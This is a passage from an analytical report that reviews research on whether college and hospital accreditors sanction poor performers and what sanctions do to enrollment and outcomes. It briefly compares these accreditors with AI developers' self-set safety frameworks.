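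There is also some evidence from hospitals, which can choose between accreditors. Kayfes (2026), in *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV, a newer rival that visits every year. The two groups differed significantly on only one of 24 measures, deaths from heart failure, which were lower under the Joint Commission. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 tests. The comparison did not adjust for differences between the hospitals, so it cannot rule out an effect of the accreditor, but there is no sign that choice has led to worse care under either one.

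Hospital accreditors compete above a common minimum because Medicare sets conditions that every participating hospital must meet. College accreditors decide for themselves what level is good enough, so they have more room to compete by being lenient. AI developers largely set that level themselves in their safety frameworks.

Researchers can test hospital accreditation against patient deaths, which occur within weeks and in large numbers, but the results of a college education take years to appear. For AI developers, the outcome that matters most is a catastrophe that may never have happened before, so researchers comparing reviewed and unreviewed companies would have almost nothing to count. Evidence on whether AI reviews work will have to come largely from repeated checks of the reviewers' findings, as it did in Gujarat.

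## What accreditors act on: counts of their decisions

Researchers can't easily compare accredited colleges with unaccredited ones, because almost every college needs accreditation for its students to receive federal aid. Instead, they have counted accreditors' decisions and looked at the reasons for them. These counts are relevant to an old criticism that accreditors check a college's procedures and pay too little attention to its results.

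The charge depends on the difference between process standards, which require an organization to have certain plans, staff or procedures, and outcome standards, which require it to reach certain results. A college that graduates 20 percent of its students could meet a process standard by showing that a committee studies the graduation rate every year and has a plan to raise it, but it would fail an outcome standard that set a minimum of 30 percent.

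Critics have made this complaint for decades. In 2006 a commission launched by Education Secretary Margaret Spellings described a "remarkable absence of accountability mechanisms" in higher education, according to Student Defense's *Putting Taxpayers and Students First*. If the critics are right, we would expect accreditors to rarely cite poor results when they sanction a college, and to rarely sanction colleges with poor results.

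### What the law and the standards require

The Higher Education Act requires accreditors to have a standard on student achievement, but leaves open what counts as achievement. The standard may differ with each college's mission, "as established by the institution", so a college can help define the success it will be judged on. The Act mentions licensing examinations, course completion and job placement only as things to consider where appropriate.

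The Act also bars the Education Department from specifying, defining or prescribing the standards that accreditors use to assess student achievement. Yet before recognizing an accreditor, the department must decide whether the accreditor's standards are effective in ensuring quality. The department told the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, that the law supplies no measure of effectiveness beyond whether each college meets its own stated objectives (GAO, *Higher Education*, 2014). In 2014 the department could not, for example, have ordered accreditors to fail every college that graduated less than a quarter of its students.

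Accreditors themselves can set such a minimum, and some do. *How College Accreditors Miss the Mark on Student Outcomes* (Flores, 2018) compared the written standards of the seven regional accreditors, which mostly oversee public and nonprofit colleges, with those of four national accreditors, which mostly oversee for-profit career schools. The national accreditors set minimum rates for results such as completion and job placement, and usually checked them every year. One required that at least 60 percent of students complete their programs. Another set minimum graduation rates between 36 and 84 percent, depending on program length.

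Most regional accreditors also collected data on outcomes every year, but none clearly defined poor performance or had a rule about what should follow from it. Flores concluded that they often judged a college by whether it had a formal process for improvement. She worked for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that had already criticized accreditors for neglecting results, but she found that they did look at outcomes.

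To see how reviewers applied the standards, Flores also read the self-studies and team reports of 14 colleges, two for each regional accreditor. The sample is small, and most of the colleges had chosen to publish their documents. She found no published self-studies from colleges with national accreditors, so she could not check in the same way whether reviewers enforced the numerical minimums. Some of those accreditors' policies allowed lenient enforcement.

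In late 2016, the regional accreditors responded to their critics by announcing a closer look at four-year colleges with graduation rates of 25 percent or less and two-year colleges with rates of 15 percent or less, about half the national average. They examined why the rates were low and what the colleges were doing about them, but the review led to no immediate sanctions. Ithaka S+R's *Improving Oversight in Higher Education* (2026) still found that accreditors emphasized student outcomes in their standards but had uneven expectations for how colleges should define, measure and act on them.

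### How often accreditors impose sanctions

GAO counted at least 984 sanctions that accreditors imposed on 621 institutions, about 8 percent of accredited institutions, from October 2009 to March 2014. Accreditors must report probations and terminations to the Education Department, and GAO asked them directly for warnings and show-cause orders that they had not reported. Accreditors put 328 institutions on probation, about 4 percent, and ended the accreditation of 66, just under 1 percent. Of those 66, 45 had received an earlier sanction in the period. More than 80 percent of the 66 were for-profit schools, which made up about 38 percent of the institutions in federal aid programs.

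More recently, the Council for Higher Education Accreditation's *Review Procedures* counted 783 institutions and programs that accreditors warned, put on probation or under a show-cause order, removed, or heard appeals from in 2023. The total includes single programs within colleges, so it cannot be converted into a rate comparable with GAO's.

A second study, *Watching the Watchdogs* (Flores 2016), shows that serious sanctions (probation and show-cause orders) depend heavily on the accreditor. It tracked those issued by six regional and four national accreditors from 2010 through 2015.

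| 2010–2015 | National accreditors | Regional accreditors |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions accredited | 2,052 | 3,391 |
| Institutions given a serious sanction | 287 (14%) | 125 (4%) |
| Sanctioned institutions that lost accreditation, where the outcome is known | 34 of 188 (18%) | 7 of 99 (7%) |
| Still under sanction, or without accreditation, after six months | 31% | 94% |
| Still under sanction, or without accreditation, after one year | 24% | 92% |

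GAO found that regional and national accreditors each sanctioned about 8 percent of their members. This finding probably differs from other counts mainly because GAO included warnings, which regional accreditors use more. Rates also varied widely within each group. The largest regional accreditor gave serious sanctions to 2 percent of its members, while a regional accreditor of community colleges gave them to 18 percent. Among the national accreditors, the highest rate was 50 percent.

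Two cases from June 2011 show the contrast in how long sanctions last. Infotech Career College, a small for-profit school in Southern California, went on probation with its national accreditor and came off it three months later. Mountain State University, a nonprofit in West Virginia, received a show-cause order from its regional accreditor, lost access to federal aid a year later and closed soon afterward. The schools may have had very different problems, and Flores did not claim that either accreditor treated its member unfairly. But a student who knew only that both schools were in serious trouble could not have known how differently their accreditors used sanctions.

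A low sanction rate is hard to interpret. National accreditors may sanction more often because the small for-profit schools they oversee get into trouble more often. Some accreditors may prefer to press a college privately before announcing a sanction. Several also told GAO that denying initial accreditation is a key way to ensure that new applicants meet minimum standards, and sanction counts don't include those denials. One accreditor's representative said that policy makers think accreditors terminate too few colleges' accreditation, but that people in the affected region may react angrily when a college loses it.

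Even so, the rates could help the Education Department decide which accreditors to examine more closely. They ranged from zero to 41 percent, but GAO found that the department had no systematic way of determining them. An accreditor applying for renewed recognition could choose which of its own cases to submit as evidence that it sanctioned colleges appropriately.

The department was also slow to follow up on individual colleges. More than 6,000 institutions were receiving federal aid, and accreditors put 93 of them on probation in fiscal year 2012. For 36 of the 93, GAO found no sign that the department had responded by December 2013. One official said her team would never respond to probations because there were too many to track.

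### What accreditors cite as reasons

GAO read the notification letters for all 127 terminations and probations in fiscal year 2012 and sorted the accreditors' reasons into seven categories. A sanction could fall into more than one category. Accreditors cited financial problems in 75 of the 127 sanctions and academic quality problems in 61. The academic quality category covered student achievement, the curriculum and other student outcomes, so a college could fall into it without having a low graduation rate.

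The emphasis on finances came from the national accreditors, who cited money problems 57 times and academic quality 27 times. Regional accreditors cited academic quality slightly more often than finances (14 times versus 12), and they cited administration and governance nearly as often.

A much lower figure has become prominent in the debate. In College 101's *Report on Oversight of College Academic Quality by Higher Education Accreditors*, Stig Leschly and Yazmin Guzman found that less than 3 percent of accreditors' actions from 2012 to 2021 disciplined a college for poor student outcomes or low-quality academic programs. For the seven regional accreditors, the share was about 1 percent. Cooper's *Accreditors rarely enforce student outcomes standards at colleges* gives the total as nearly 32,000 actions, though College 101's own summary puts it at roughly 40,000. Cooper, who supports the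 study's conclusion, discloses that he once worked for College 101 as a paid consultant.

Leschly and Guzman calculated this figure as a share of accreditors' actions in general, and the federal database they used records routine renewals as well as sanctions. At the pace GAO observed, accreditors would impose about 2,200 sanctions in ten years. Even if all of them concerned student outcomes, they would make up only about 7 percent of 32,000 actions. The figure therefore mostly reflects how rarely accreditors impose sanctions, and it does not mean that 97 percent of sanctions are about something other than quality.

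In *College Accreditation Does Not Guarantee Good Student Outcomes*, Cooper chose a more useful denominator, counting only adverse actions, such as warnings, probations and losses of accreditation, at colleges whose typical program left students financially worse off. He applied Leschly and Guzman's definition to these actions and found that fewer than a third cited student outcomes or academic quality.

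| Study | Actions in the denominator | Share citing academic quality or student outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | 127 terminations and probations, fiscal year 2012 | 48% |
| Cooper | Adverse actions against colleges with poor financial returns, since 2010 | Less than a third |
| Leschly and Guzman | Nearly 32,000 accreditor actions, 2012–2021 | Less than 3% |

The studies also define quality differently, so their shares are not directly comparable. But the first two suggest that academic concerns play a substantial part when accreditors punish a college. The critics have a stronger case when they look at colleges with poor results and count how many of them accreditors have disciplined.

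### Whether colleges with poor results face sanctions

Leschly and Guzman found that between 2012 and 2021, accreditors took disciplinary action over quality against only 83 (about 7 percent) of 1,146 colleges with graduation rates below 40 percent. Most of the colleges disciplined for quality were small certificate schools, especially beauty schools. Colleges with low graduation rates, high default rates or low earnings among former students were no more likely to face discipline than colleges with average results.

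Cooper found more of a connection between accreditors' actions and student outcomes. He estimated the return on a degree by comparing the lifetime earnings it adds with tuition and time out of work, and accounting for the risk of dropping out. Accreditors had taken adverse action against 16 percent of the colleges where the typical bachelor's degree had a negative return, compared with 5 percent of those where the return was positive. At schools offering shorter programs, the shares were 37 and 18 percent. Most colleges with negative returns had therefore faced no adverse action. Cooper cautioned that accreditors may have been reacting to something else that often accompanies poor returns, such as weak finances.

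GAO also used a statistical model to test whether accreditors were more likely to sanction institutions with weak student outcomes. It combined graduation, dropout, loan default and several other measures into one score, then compared the weakest quarter of institutions with the strongest. Across all accreditors, the weakest quarter were no more likely to receive probation or lose accreditation. But institutions with weak finances were more likely to receive one of these sanctions, under both regional and national accreditors.

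The overall result on student outcomes combines regional and national accreditors, which differed. Regional accreditors were more likely to act against institutions with weak outcomes, including low graduation rates and high dropout rates, even after GAO adjusted for how many students were poor, older, part-time, Black or Hispanic. National accreditors were no more likely to act against institutions with weak outcomes than against others.

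This is surprising, because the national accreditors are the ones with numerical minimums. They may have enforced those minimums using results that the federal data don't cover, such as job placement. They may also have set the minimums low or excused schools that missed them, as Flores suspected. We can't tell from GAO's data which explanation is right, but the comparison gives reason to doubt that adding a numerical minimum to a standard is enough to change which colleges face sanctions.

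GAO's finding shows how sanctions corresponded to federal data, but not whether accreditors had good reasons for decisions that departed from the data. GAO did not try to model everything an accreditor considers, and it acknowledged that a single measure need not predict sanctions at every college.

### Would numbers pick out the same colleges?

Klasik and Hutt (2018), in *Bobbing for Bad Apples*, looked at those departures more closely. They began with the common view that accreditors correctly recognize bad colleges but act against too few of them. If that were true, the colleges that accreditors did sanction should share a statistical profile, which a regulator could use to find similar colleges that had escaped sanction.

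Klasik and Hutt matched federal records of accreditors' actions with data on graduation, loan defaults and price. They also ran the comparison on the records Flores collected for her 2016 study. The data covered the academic years 2011–12 to 2014–15 and included only two-year and four-year colleges that grant degrees. Neither set of records gave the reasons for sanctions, but schools that don't grant degrees account for most sanctions over money, so excluding them kept the comparison closer to academic quality.

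A college's graduation rate depends partly on the students it enrolls, so Klasik and Hutt also predicted each college's rate from its size and type, the race of its students and the share of them with Pell Grants. A college that graduated 40 percent of its students when the model predicted 50 percent would score 10 points below expectation.

They first compared averages. In the federal records, the results were as follows.

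| Average result | Lost accreditation | On probation | Accredited, no adverse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduation rate, four-year colleges | 37.1% | 31.0% | 48.0% |
| Loan default rate, four-year colleges | 12.8% | 13.7% | 8.9% |
| Graduation rate, two-year colleges | 61.5% | 41.9% | 43.5% |

On average, four-year colleges in trouble with their accreditors had lower graduation rates and higher loan default rates than other four-year colleges. Their students' backgrounds did not explain the gap in graduation rates, since these colleges also fell 12 to 13 percentage points below the rates predicted from those backgrounds.

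Klasik and Hutt then compared colleges in good standing with those that lost accreditation. About 151 four-year colleges in good standing, 6 percent of the total, had a lower graduation rate than the worst college that lost accreditation. Some 31 percent had a lower rate than the average college that lost it, and 430 colleges did worse than that average on both graduation and defaults.

The figure of 151 is fragile because it depends on the graduation rate of one college, the lowest in a very small group. The federal records contained only 79 terminations and probations in all. The comparison with the average is somewhat more reliable, and many more colleges fall below that average. A regulator that used it as a cutoff would have to treat nearly a third of four-year colleges as failing. Klasik and Hutt doubted that anyone would believe a threat to close so many.

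Among two-year colleges, by contrast, those that lost accreditation had a much higher average graduation rate than those that kept it. This is partly because federal data counted students who transferred to another college as dropouts, which lowered the graduation rates of public community colleges, many of which have preparing students to transfer as a main purpose. The accredited public two-year colleges averaged 27 percent, and the for-profit ones 60 percent.

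The mix of colleges therefore affects the comparison. Among for-profit two-year colleges, those that lost accreditation had an average graduation rate of 50 percent, 10 points below those that kept it. The few public two-year colleges that lost accreditation had unusually high graduation rates. A regulator that ranked all two-year colleges by graduation and default rates would mostly flag public community colleges, even though policy makers often worry more about for-profit ones.

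Klasik and Hutt also reversed the test, asking whether a cutoff based on graduation rates, adjusted for each college's students, would have caught the colleges that accreditors sanctioned. Of the four-year colleges on probation, 57 percent fell in the bottom quarter, compared with 25 percent of those in good standing. A cutoff at the bottom quarter would therefore have caught more than half of the four-year colleges on probation, along with many others. It would have missed most of the two-year colleges that lost accreditation, since two thirds of them were in the top quarter.

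Klasik and Hutt concluded that accreditors and outcome data measure "distinct, complementary" kinds of quality. The results rule out the simple explanation that accreditors are inattentive, because the colleges they punished had no distinctive profile that a regulator could use to identify them. But a mismatch with the data doesn't prove that accreditors notice something valuable. They could also be acting on things that matter little to students, or acting inconsistently. Klasik and Hutt acknowledged that the two-year results could reflect either important nuance or "a seeming blindness to performance outcomes".

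Graduation rates were unavailable for 32 percent of the colleges that had lost accreditation or were on probation in the federal records, about twice the share for colleges overall. If the colleges with missing data had the lowest rates, accreditors' decisions match graduation rates better than the study suggests.

### The reasons in one accreditor's letters

Decision letters show in more detail what accreditors act on, because they list each problem the commission saw. Ithaka S+R coded 438 letters issued from 2014 to 2024 by WSCUC, the accreditor of Pacific Union College. It classed 359 as positive, mostly renewals, and 68 as negative, made up of 37 notices of concern and 31 sanctions. It then grouped the 41 criteria in WSCUC's standards into eight themes and recorded which themes each letter raised as a problem or an area for improvement.

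| Theme | Positive letters citing it | Negative letters citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial responsibility | 62% | 88% |
| Planning and continuous improvement | 82% | 65% |
| Academic quality | 81% | 61% |
| Student outcomes and success | 60% | 42% |

Student outcomes came up often, but more often in letters renewing a college's accreditation than in letters threatening it. For example, in 2019 WSCUC renewed the accreditation of California State University, Los Angeles for the full ten years, praised its progress on graduation rates, and asked it to keep raising them. Letters that carried a penalty or formal concern were mostly about money. This fits Flores's finding that regional accreditors look at outcomes without tying them to consequences.

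Some of the gap may come from how the letters were written and coded. Renewal letters list a broad range of things to improve. For negative letters, Ithaka S+R recorded the standards that the college was failing or in danger of failing, which could be a shorter list. That would lower the figures for every theme in negative letters, making the rise in financial citations stronger evidence than the fall in outcome citations. The mix of colleges also contributes to the gap, because 70 percent of letters to public colleges cited student outcomes, a higher share than for other colleges, and only one letter to a public college was negative.

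A more serious gap in the archive is that WSCUC posts letters only for colleges that currently hold accreditation or are candidates for it. The sample therefore omits colleges that had lost accreditation by the time Ithaka S+R collected the letters. Withdrawing accreditation is the commission's greatest power, and if it did so because some colleges' students did badly, the letters explaining why are missing. The study also covers only one accreditor, and GAO's figures for 2012 suggest that regional accreditors as a group gave academic quality more weight in their probations and terminations.

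It is reasonable for accreditors to worry about money first, because a college that runs out of it may close with students halfway through their degrees, and accreditors can find the warning signs in audited accounts. Accreditors told GAO that they had regular procedures for checking finances, but that academic quality was harder to monitor because the available information was poorer. However, a review centered on solvency gives a financially sound college little reason to change, even if its students seldom graduate.

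### The case against judging by results

Accreditors and colleges have replied that outcome measures are a poor basis for punishment. One objection is that results depend heavily on whom a college admits, so a graduation target can reward selective admissions more than good teaching. Klasik and Hutt calculated that at least two million Pell Grant recipients attended colleges with worse results than the average college under sanction. Punishing those colleges might force some to close and leave students with nowhere better to go.

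This is a strong argument against a single raw graduation target, but a weaker one against a target adjusted for the students a college enrolls. If the adjustment lowers a college's target because its students are low-income, however, a regulator may come to accept poor results for those students. The objection also does not explain why accreditors leave a college alone when it does far worse than others with similar students.

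Measures can also mislead because the data are bad. Besides miscounting transfers, the federal graduation rates in these studies covered only first-time, full-time students, who can be a minority at a community college. In Klasik and Hutt's data, 40 percent of colleges lacked either a graduation rate or a default rate. Better records could fix much of this.

Gaming is harder to fix. Since the 1990s, the government has cut off federal aid to colleges whose former students default on their loans too often. Klasik and Hutt cite evidence that some colleges lowered their default rates by steering borrowers toward choices that helped the college more than the borrower. For instance, a borrower with permission to pause payments does not count as in default, but may owe more in the end. Yet the rule also drove out some of the worst programs and pushed others to improve. A minimum standard that colleges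 can partly game may still do more good than no minimum.

The colleges' deepest objection is that common measures don't account for a particular college's purpose. The American Council on Education's task force report *Assuring Academic Quality* warned that common standards set without regard to a college's goals would undermine higher education, even if accreditors set them. Visiting reviewers can notice things that statistics several years old would not show, such as that a new president has begun to repair a failing college or that a good graduation rate comes from easy courses.

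Reviewers may well see such things, but the studies offer little evidence about how often they do or how accurately they judge what they see. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow colleges that reviewers excused despite poor numbers and see whether those colleges improved more than similar ones that received no such judgment. Ithaka S+R did not link its letters to later results, and Klasik and Hutt compared colleges at one point in time.

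Klasik and Hutt proposed combining numbers with judgment. A regulator would set a fairly low minimum and enforce it firmly, but reviewers could consider a college's students and recent progress when it fell near the minimum. A college might receive a warning in its first year of low graduation rates and lose 10 percent of its federal aid if they stayed low. This would give regulators a penalty mild enough to impose. Klasik and Hutt also warned, drawing on research on other institutions, that numbers tend to displace expert judgment because they look more objective. Reviewers who know that a college has passed the numerical test may find it harder to insist that something is wrong.

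## What happens after a sanction: statistical studies

A warning or probation leaves federal aid in place, but it may still cost a college money if applicants hear of it and enroll elsewhere. It may also help students if the college fixes the problems the commission found. Researchers have measured the effect on enrollment a few times but have barely studied whether the colleges improve.

### Comparing changes over time

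Accreditors don't put colleges on probation at random, so researchers cannot rely on an experiment like the one in Gujarat. Most instead compare how sanctioned colleges and similar unsanctioned ones changed over the same period. Suppose a college with 5,000 students goes on probation and has 4,600 two years later, a fall of 8 percent. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, for example because the region had fewer high school graduates. If similar colleges without a sanction shrank by 3 percent over the same two years, the estimated effect of probation is a fall of 5 percentage points.

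Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one change from another. Colleges on probation may always have been smaller or poorer than the others, but the subtraction removes constant differences like these.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sanction. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, so they check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier years. If the college had already been losing 4 percent of its students every year while the others lost 1 or 2 percent, the fall of 8 percent would only continue an old trend.

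A comparison that passes this check can still mislead if something else happens at the same time as the sanction. A financial scandal might lead to both probation and bad headlines, and the estimated effect of probation would then include the effect of the headlines. A single case with no control group is even weaker evidence. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *For City College of San Francisco, New Year a Matter of Survival* reported that the college lost more than 20 percent of its students in two years amid trouble with its accreditor, but that figure alone doesn't show how many would have left anyway.

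A study can also exaggerate the effect of a sanction if students who avoid the sanctioned college enroll at colleges in the control group. The calculation then counts those students twice, once as a loss for the sanctioned college and once as a gain for the control group.

When colleges change on different dates, simple versions of the method use those that changed early as part of the control group for those that changed later. If the early group is still improving, the later group looks worse than it should. Newer methods avoid this by comparing each college only with those that have not yet changed.

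### Enrollment after a warning or probation

The main study of sanctions and enrollment is by Christopher Burnett, an education researcher then at the University of Houston. He used data from 2006 to 2018 on 847 colleges overseen by the Southern Association of Colleges and Schools Commission on Colleges (SACSCOC), the accreditor historically responsible for the South. He reported in The Conversation that enrollment was 5 to 10 percent lower after a warning or probation, and that the declines came in the second, third and fourth years.

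Under SACSCOC policy (2019), a college that falls short of the standards has two years to correct the problem, and may receive a warning or probation if it doesn't show progress. The accreditor can impose probation, the more serious sanction, without first issuing a warning. Burnett's results differed by type of college.

| Type of college | Sanction before the decline | Fall in enrollment |
|---|---|---|
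| Private nonprofit, four-year | Warning | 7.7%, after two years |
| Public, four-year | Probation | 5.5%, after two years |
| Public, two-year | Probation | 9.4%, more rapid than at four-year colleges |

Burnett's dissertation, *College and University Accreditation*, found that public colleges lost students only after probation. It estimated declines of 4.9 and 8.1 percent for the two public groups, but these figures are less precise than they look. Burnett also looked at several combinations of college, sanction and year, so one of the three declines could be due to chance, though it is less likely that all three are. His separate article, *Accreditation sanctions and community college enrollment* (2021), also found a decline at community colleges in the year after a sanction.

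The delay at four-year colleges is what we would expect if sanctions mainly deter new applicants, because total enrollment also includes students who arrived before the sanction and may prefer to finish their degrees. If a college has four classes of equal size and no enrolled students leave, two new classes would each have to be about 15 percent smaller than usual to lower total enrollment by 7.7 percent. The effect on applicants' choices could therefore be larger than the drop in total enrollment suggests.

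Burnett found that enrollment fell after the sanctions but not before them, which counts against the idea that these colleges were already shrinking. The relationship held when he controlled for graduation rates, but he did not know why enrollment fell. Federal law gives a college seven business days to notify current and prospective students that it is on probation, and nobody has established how many students receive the notice or understand it.

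Burnett offered other explanations to Higher Ed Dive. A college might respond to a sanction by closing programs or raising its admission standards, and either would reduce enrollment even if no applicant had heard of the sanction. A scandal could also cause both the sanction and the decline. Because a scandal can break suddenly, the absence of an earlier decline doesn't rule out this explanation.

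The study also can't show whether the students who stayed away were better off, because some may have chosen a stronger college and others may have given up on college altogether. Lower enrollment is not evidence of how well the remaining students were taught, either.

For the college, though, the loss is substantial. If enrollment fell 7.7 percent at a hypothetical private college with 2,000 students who each pay $15,000 a year after discounts, the college would have 154 fewer students and lose $2.3 million a year in revenue. If the loss lasted from the second year through the fourth, it would total about $7 million, more than the moderate penalty in the earlier deterrence example. A warning may therefore deter colleges even though it does not affect their federal aid.

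Accreditors often sanction colleges for financial problems, which can become harder to fix if a college loses tuition revenue. In his dissertation, Burnett found that enrollment, insolvency and running a deficit were all significantly related to a college's risk of closing.

The dissertation also reports that historically Black colleges and universities had three times the odds of a negative accreditation action after adjustment for certain other factors, though those factors may not capture every relevant difference between colleges. If some of the gap reflects bias among reviewers, lower enrollment compounds the harm of an unfair sanction. UNCF, an organization that supports these colleges, criticized SACSCOC over the disparity in 2019 and recommended that an outside group examine its peer review.

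### When colleges lose federal aid

Burnett's colleges kept their federal aid. Researchers have studied what happens when a college loses it by using a 1989 federal rule that tied aid to an outcome standard. The standard was a college's default rate, the share of its former students who defaulted on their loans within two years of starting repayment. In most years, a college lost access to federal loans if its rate stayed above 25 percent for three years in a row. It could also lose Pell Grants if its rate was above 40 percent in a single year. The penalty lasted for the rest of that year and at least two more.

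By September 1995 the government had imposed this penalty on more than 1,200 of the nearly 3,000 for-profit colleges that had taken part in the aid programs before the rule. *Where Do Students Go When For-Profit Colleges Lose Federal Aid?* (Cellini, Darolia and Turner, 2020) estimated that a sanctioned for-profit college's annual enrollment fell by 68 percent. The data cover recipients of Pell Grants, the low-income students most likely to depend on federal aid.

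They also counted enrollment at every other college in the same county that took part in the aid programs. In *What Happens to Students When the Federal Government Sanctions Colleges?*, Darolia gives the example of a for-profit college in Fayette County, Kentucky, that the government sanctioned in 1992. The researchers would compare enrollment in that county before and after the sanction, adjusting for the trend in similar counties. Students who moved to a college across town would then appear in the results and not distort the control group. Counties were a reasonable stand-in for local markets in the 1990s, before most students could study online.

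For every 100 students that for-profit colleges lost because of a sanction, local community colleges gained 60 to 70. Total enrollment in the county fell by only about 2 percent, partly because the sanctioned schools were small compared with the public colleges. The data cover total enrollment rather than individual students, so it is unclear what the other 30 to 40 did. Some probably gave up on college, and others may have enrolled at schools outside the federal aid programs.

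When a for-profit college was sanctioned, nearby for-profit colleges lost about 2 percent of their own Pell Grant students. Cellini, Darolia and Turner (2018) found in an earlier draft of *Where Do Students Go when For-Profit Colleges Lose Federal Aid?* that the losses were usually larger at schools teaching the same field as the sanctioned college, such as beauty or business. This suggests that applicants treated one school's sanction as information about similar schools. Darolia quotes the founder of a for-profit college who complained in 1991 that damage to "any private career school affects every other school."

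The sizes of these effects changed between versions of the study, but the direction of every main result stayed the same. In the draft, the fall at sanctioned colleges was 40 percent, and the share absorbed by community colleges was 40 to 60 percent.

Many sanctioned colleges appealed, and they could keep offering aid during the appeal, which usually took a year or two. For most of the period, the researchers couldn't see which appeals succeeded, so their estimates average the effect of losing aid with the effect of being threatened but keeping it. They could see the final outcomes for sanctions threatened from 1997 to 2000, and 95 percent of those led to a loss of aid.

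There is some evidence that students gained from the change. Borrowing and defaults among for-profit students fell in counties with sanctions, and they did not rise at community colleges even though enrollment there grew. From these totals, the researchers estimated that about 70 percent of the students who stopped borrowing would otherwise have defaulted. They call this evidence suggestive. Avoiding a default is a narrower benefit than completing a good education, and the study did not measure learning or graduation.

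The results may not apply to other kinds of college. Darolia reports that enrollment did not shift similarly when the government sanctioned public or nonprofit colleges. For-profit colleges charged more than community colleges, offered little aid of their own and often drew most of their revenue from federal programs. Community colleges today may also have less room for students who leave for-profit colleges.

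The default rule later became much less effective. From 2003 to 2013 the government sanctioned only 27 institutions under it, and 23 of those kept their aid on appeal. Some for-profit companies had learned to manage their default rates, for example by manipulating the federal identification numbers that the government used to group their campuses. The economist Adam Looney told the Senate HELP Committee that such federal rules had worked in the past but were "no longer effective". He recommended measuring how much of their loans former students had repaid.

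### Dashboards and benchmarks

Accreditors can also press colleges to improve without punishing them. Several of the former regional accreditors have built interactive dashboards of figures such as graduation rates, or have begun benchmarking colleges against similar ones. WSCUC, for example, started a benchmarking pilot in 2020 and opened a public dashboard in August 2021. The Middle States accreditor checks its members' figures every year, and in 2023 it requested 81 additional reports on student achievement.

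Ithaka S+R's *Understanding the Impact of Data-Driven Accreditor Practices on Student Outcomes* (2026) tested whether students benefit when accreditors adopt public dashboards, internal dashboards, public reports on outcomes or benchmarking policies. Using data from 2014 to 2023, it compared colleges whose accreditor had adopted at least one of these with colleges whose accreditor had not yet adopted any.

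| Change after adoption | Four-year colleges | Two-year colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Retention (students who return the next fall) | Up 0.5 points | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
| Graduation rate | Up 0.3 points, not significant | Up 0.7 points, weakly significant |
| Loan default rate | Down 0.4 points, but prior trends differed | Almost no change |
| Degrees and certificates per 100 students | Almost no change | Down 3.2, but prior trends differed |

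These are small changes. In an entering class of 1,200, a rise of 0.5 percentage points in retention means six more students return for a second year. The change in defaults is four fewer per 1,000 borrowers.

Each of the two positive results at four-year colleges also has a weakness. Default rates were already moving differently in the two groups before the accreditors changed their practices, so the later fall may continue an older trend. The retention result did not have this problem, but when Ithaka S+R reran the analysis with two newer methods designed for changes made on different dates, both showed a similar rise that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

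The gains also faded. In a version of the analysis that allowed effects to change over time, retention at four-year colleges rose by 0.75 points at first, but the gain then shrank by 0.22 points a year. At that pace it would disappear in a little over three years, and the improvement in default rates would disappear in about three. Accreditors that adopted more of the practices did no better than those that adopted one.

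Only five accreditors made a change that the study could use. The Higher Learning Commission, the largest, had used internal dashboards since 2010, so there was no earlier period for comparison, and the accreditor for community colleges in the West adopted its first practice after the data ended. With so few changes, the effect of any other reform at one of the five could be mistaken for an effect of its dashboard. The calculations accounted for each college's similarity from year to year, but not for anything that colleges under the same accreditor have in common, so the results probably look more certain than they are.

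The dates are another difficulty. Three of the five accreditors made their first change in 2020 or 2021, during the pandemic, when the federal government paused student loan payments and defaults fell across the country. Colleges with high default rates had more room to improve, whatever their accreditor did. Ithaka S+R writes that SACSCOC had used internal dashboards since 2018, but the analysis counts it as starting in 2021. If the earlier date is right, then for three years the control group included colleges whose accreditor already had a dashboard.

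Ithaka S+R concluded that data and benchmarking "are not strong levers" on their own, and suggested tying them to clear expectations and consequences. The conclusion follows from the study's results. The suggestion is plausible, but the study did not compare accreditors that attached consequences to their data with those that did not.

### Federal pressure on accreditors

The government can also try to improve colleges indirectly, by changing what it asks of accreditors. Ithaka S+R's *Overseeing the Overseers* (2022) examined two such attempts. The first was the 2008 revision of the Higher Education Act, which led SACSCOC to adopt new standards from January 2012. Ithaka S+R compared colleges that began their reviews in 2009 or 2010, under the old standards, with colleges that began theirs in 2012 to 2014, under the new ones.

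| Bachelor's degrees per 100 full-time-equivalent students | 2009–2011 | 2012–2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleges reviewed under the old standards | 20.44 | 19.98 | −0.46 |
| Colleges reviewed under the new standards | 18.93 | 19.80 | +0.87 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 1.33 |

After adjusting for differences between the colleges, the study estimated about one extra degree per 100 students. The margin of error runs from one fewer degree to three more, so the effect could be anything from a small decline to a useful improvement. The study found no significant change in students' debt or loan repayment either.

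The law was unlikely to change much, because it let accreditors and colleges decide what counts as student achievement. Colleges reviewed under the new rules were about three percentage points more likely to have SACSCOC deny renewal and impose a sanction. But the total number of negative actions did not rise.

The second attempt was a federal dashboard, which NACIQI began using in 2016 to compare accreditors on their colleges' graduation rates, default rates and debt. It also questioned accreditors about the figures in public hearings. Ithaka S+R tracked 3,783 institutions from 2012 to 2019. Default rates fell by about half a point when the dashboard appeared, and graduation rates at colleges offering shorter programs rose by 1.3 points. Graduation rates then improved faster than before, by 0.7 to 0.9 points a year.

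This analysis had no control group, because the dashboard covered every accreditor at once. It relied on a break in the trend in 2016, but other things were changing around that time, including the Education Department's 2015 release of College Scorecard, a public website on costs and outcomes. When Ithaka S+R repeated the calculation as if the change had come in 2015, it again found improvements. It acknowledged that it could not separate the dashboard's effect from College Scorecard's, but still thought that "shining a spotlight" on accreditors of weak colleges might do more than anything else to help students quickly. Its 2026 results, which used a control group, give less support to that view.

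### Whether sanctioned colleges improve

None of these studies shows whether a warning or probation leads a college to teach better, graduate more students or manage its money more carefully, and there is very little evidence on this question. In 2022, Ithaka S+R identified the effect of sanctions on student outcomes as a subject for future research. Its 2026 study examined how accreditors use data but did not address sanctions.

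Better evidence would be hard to collect. Accreditors tend to sanction colleges when they are doing unusually badly, and some would recover without any pressure. A college that has a terrible financial year, for example, will often do better the next. Colleges that close also disappear from the data, so sanctions may appear to have improved the survivors. And a sanction may get a college to fix its finances, as intended, without changing its graduation rate.

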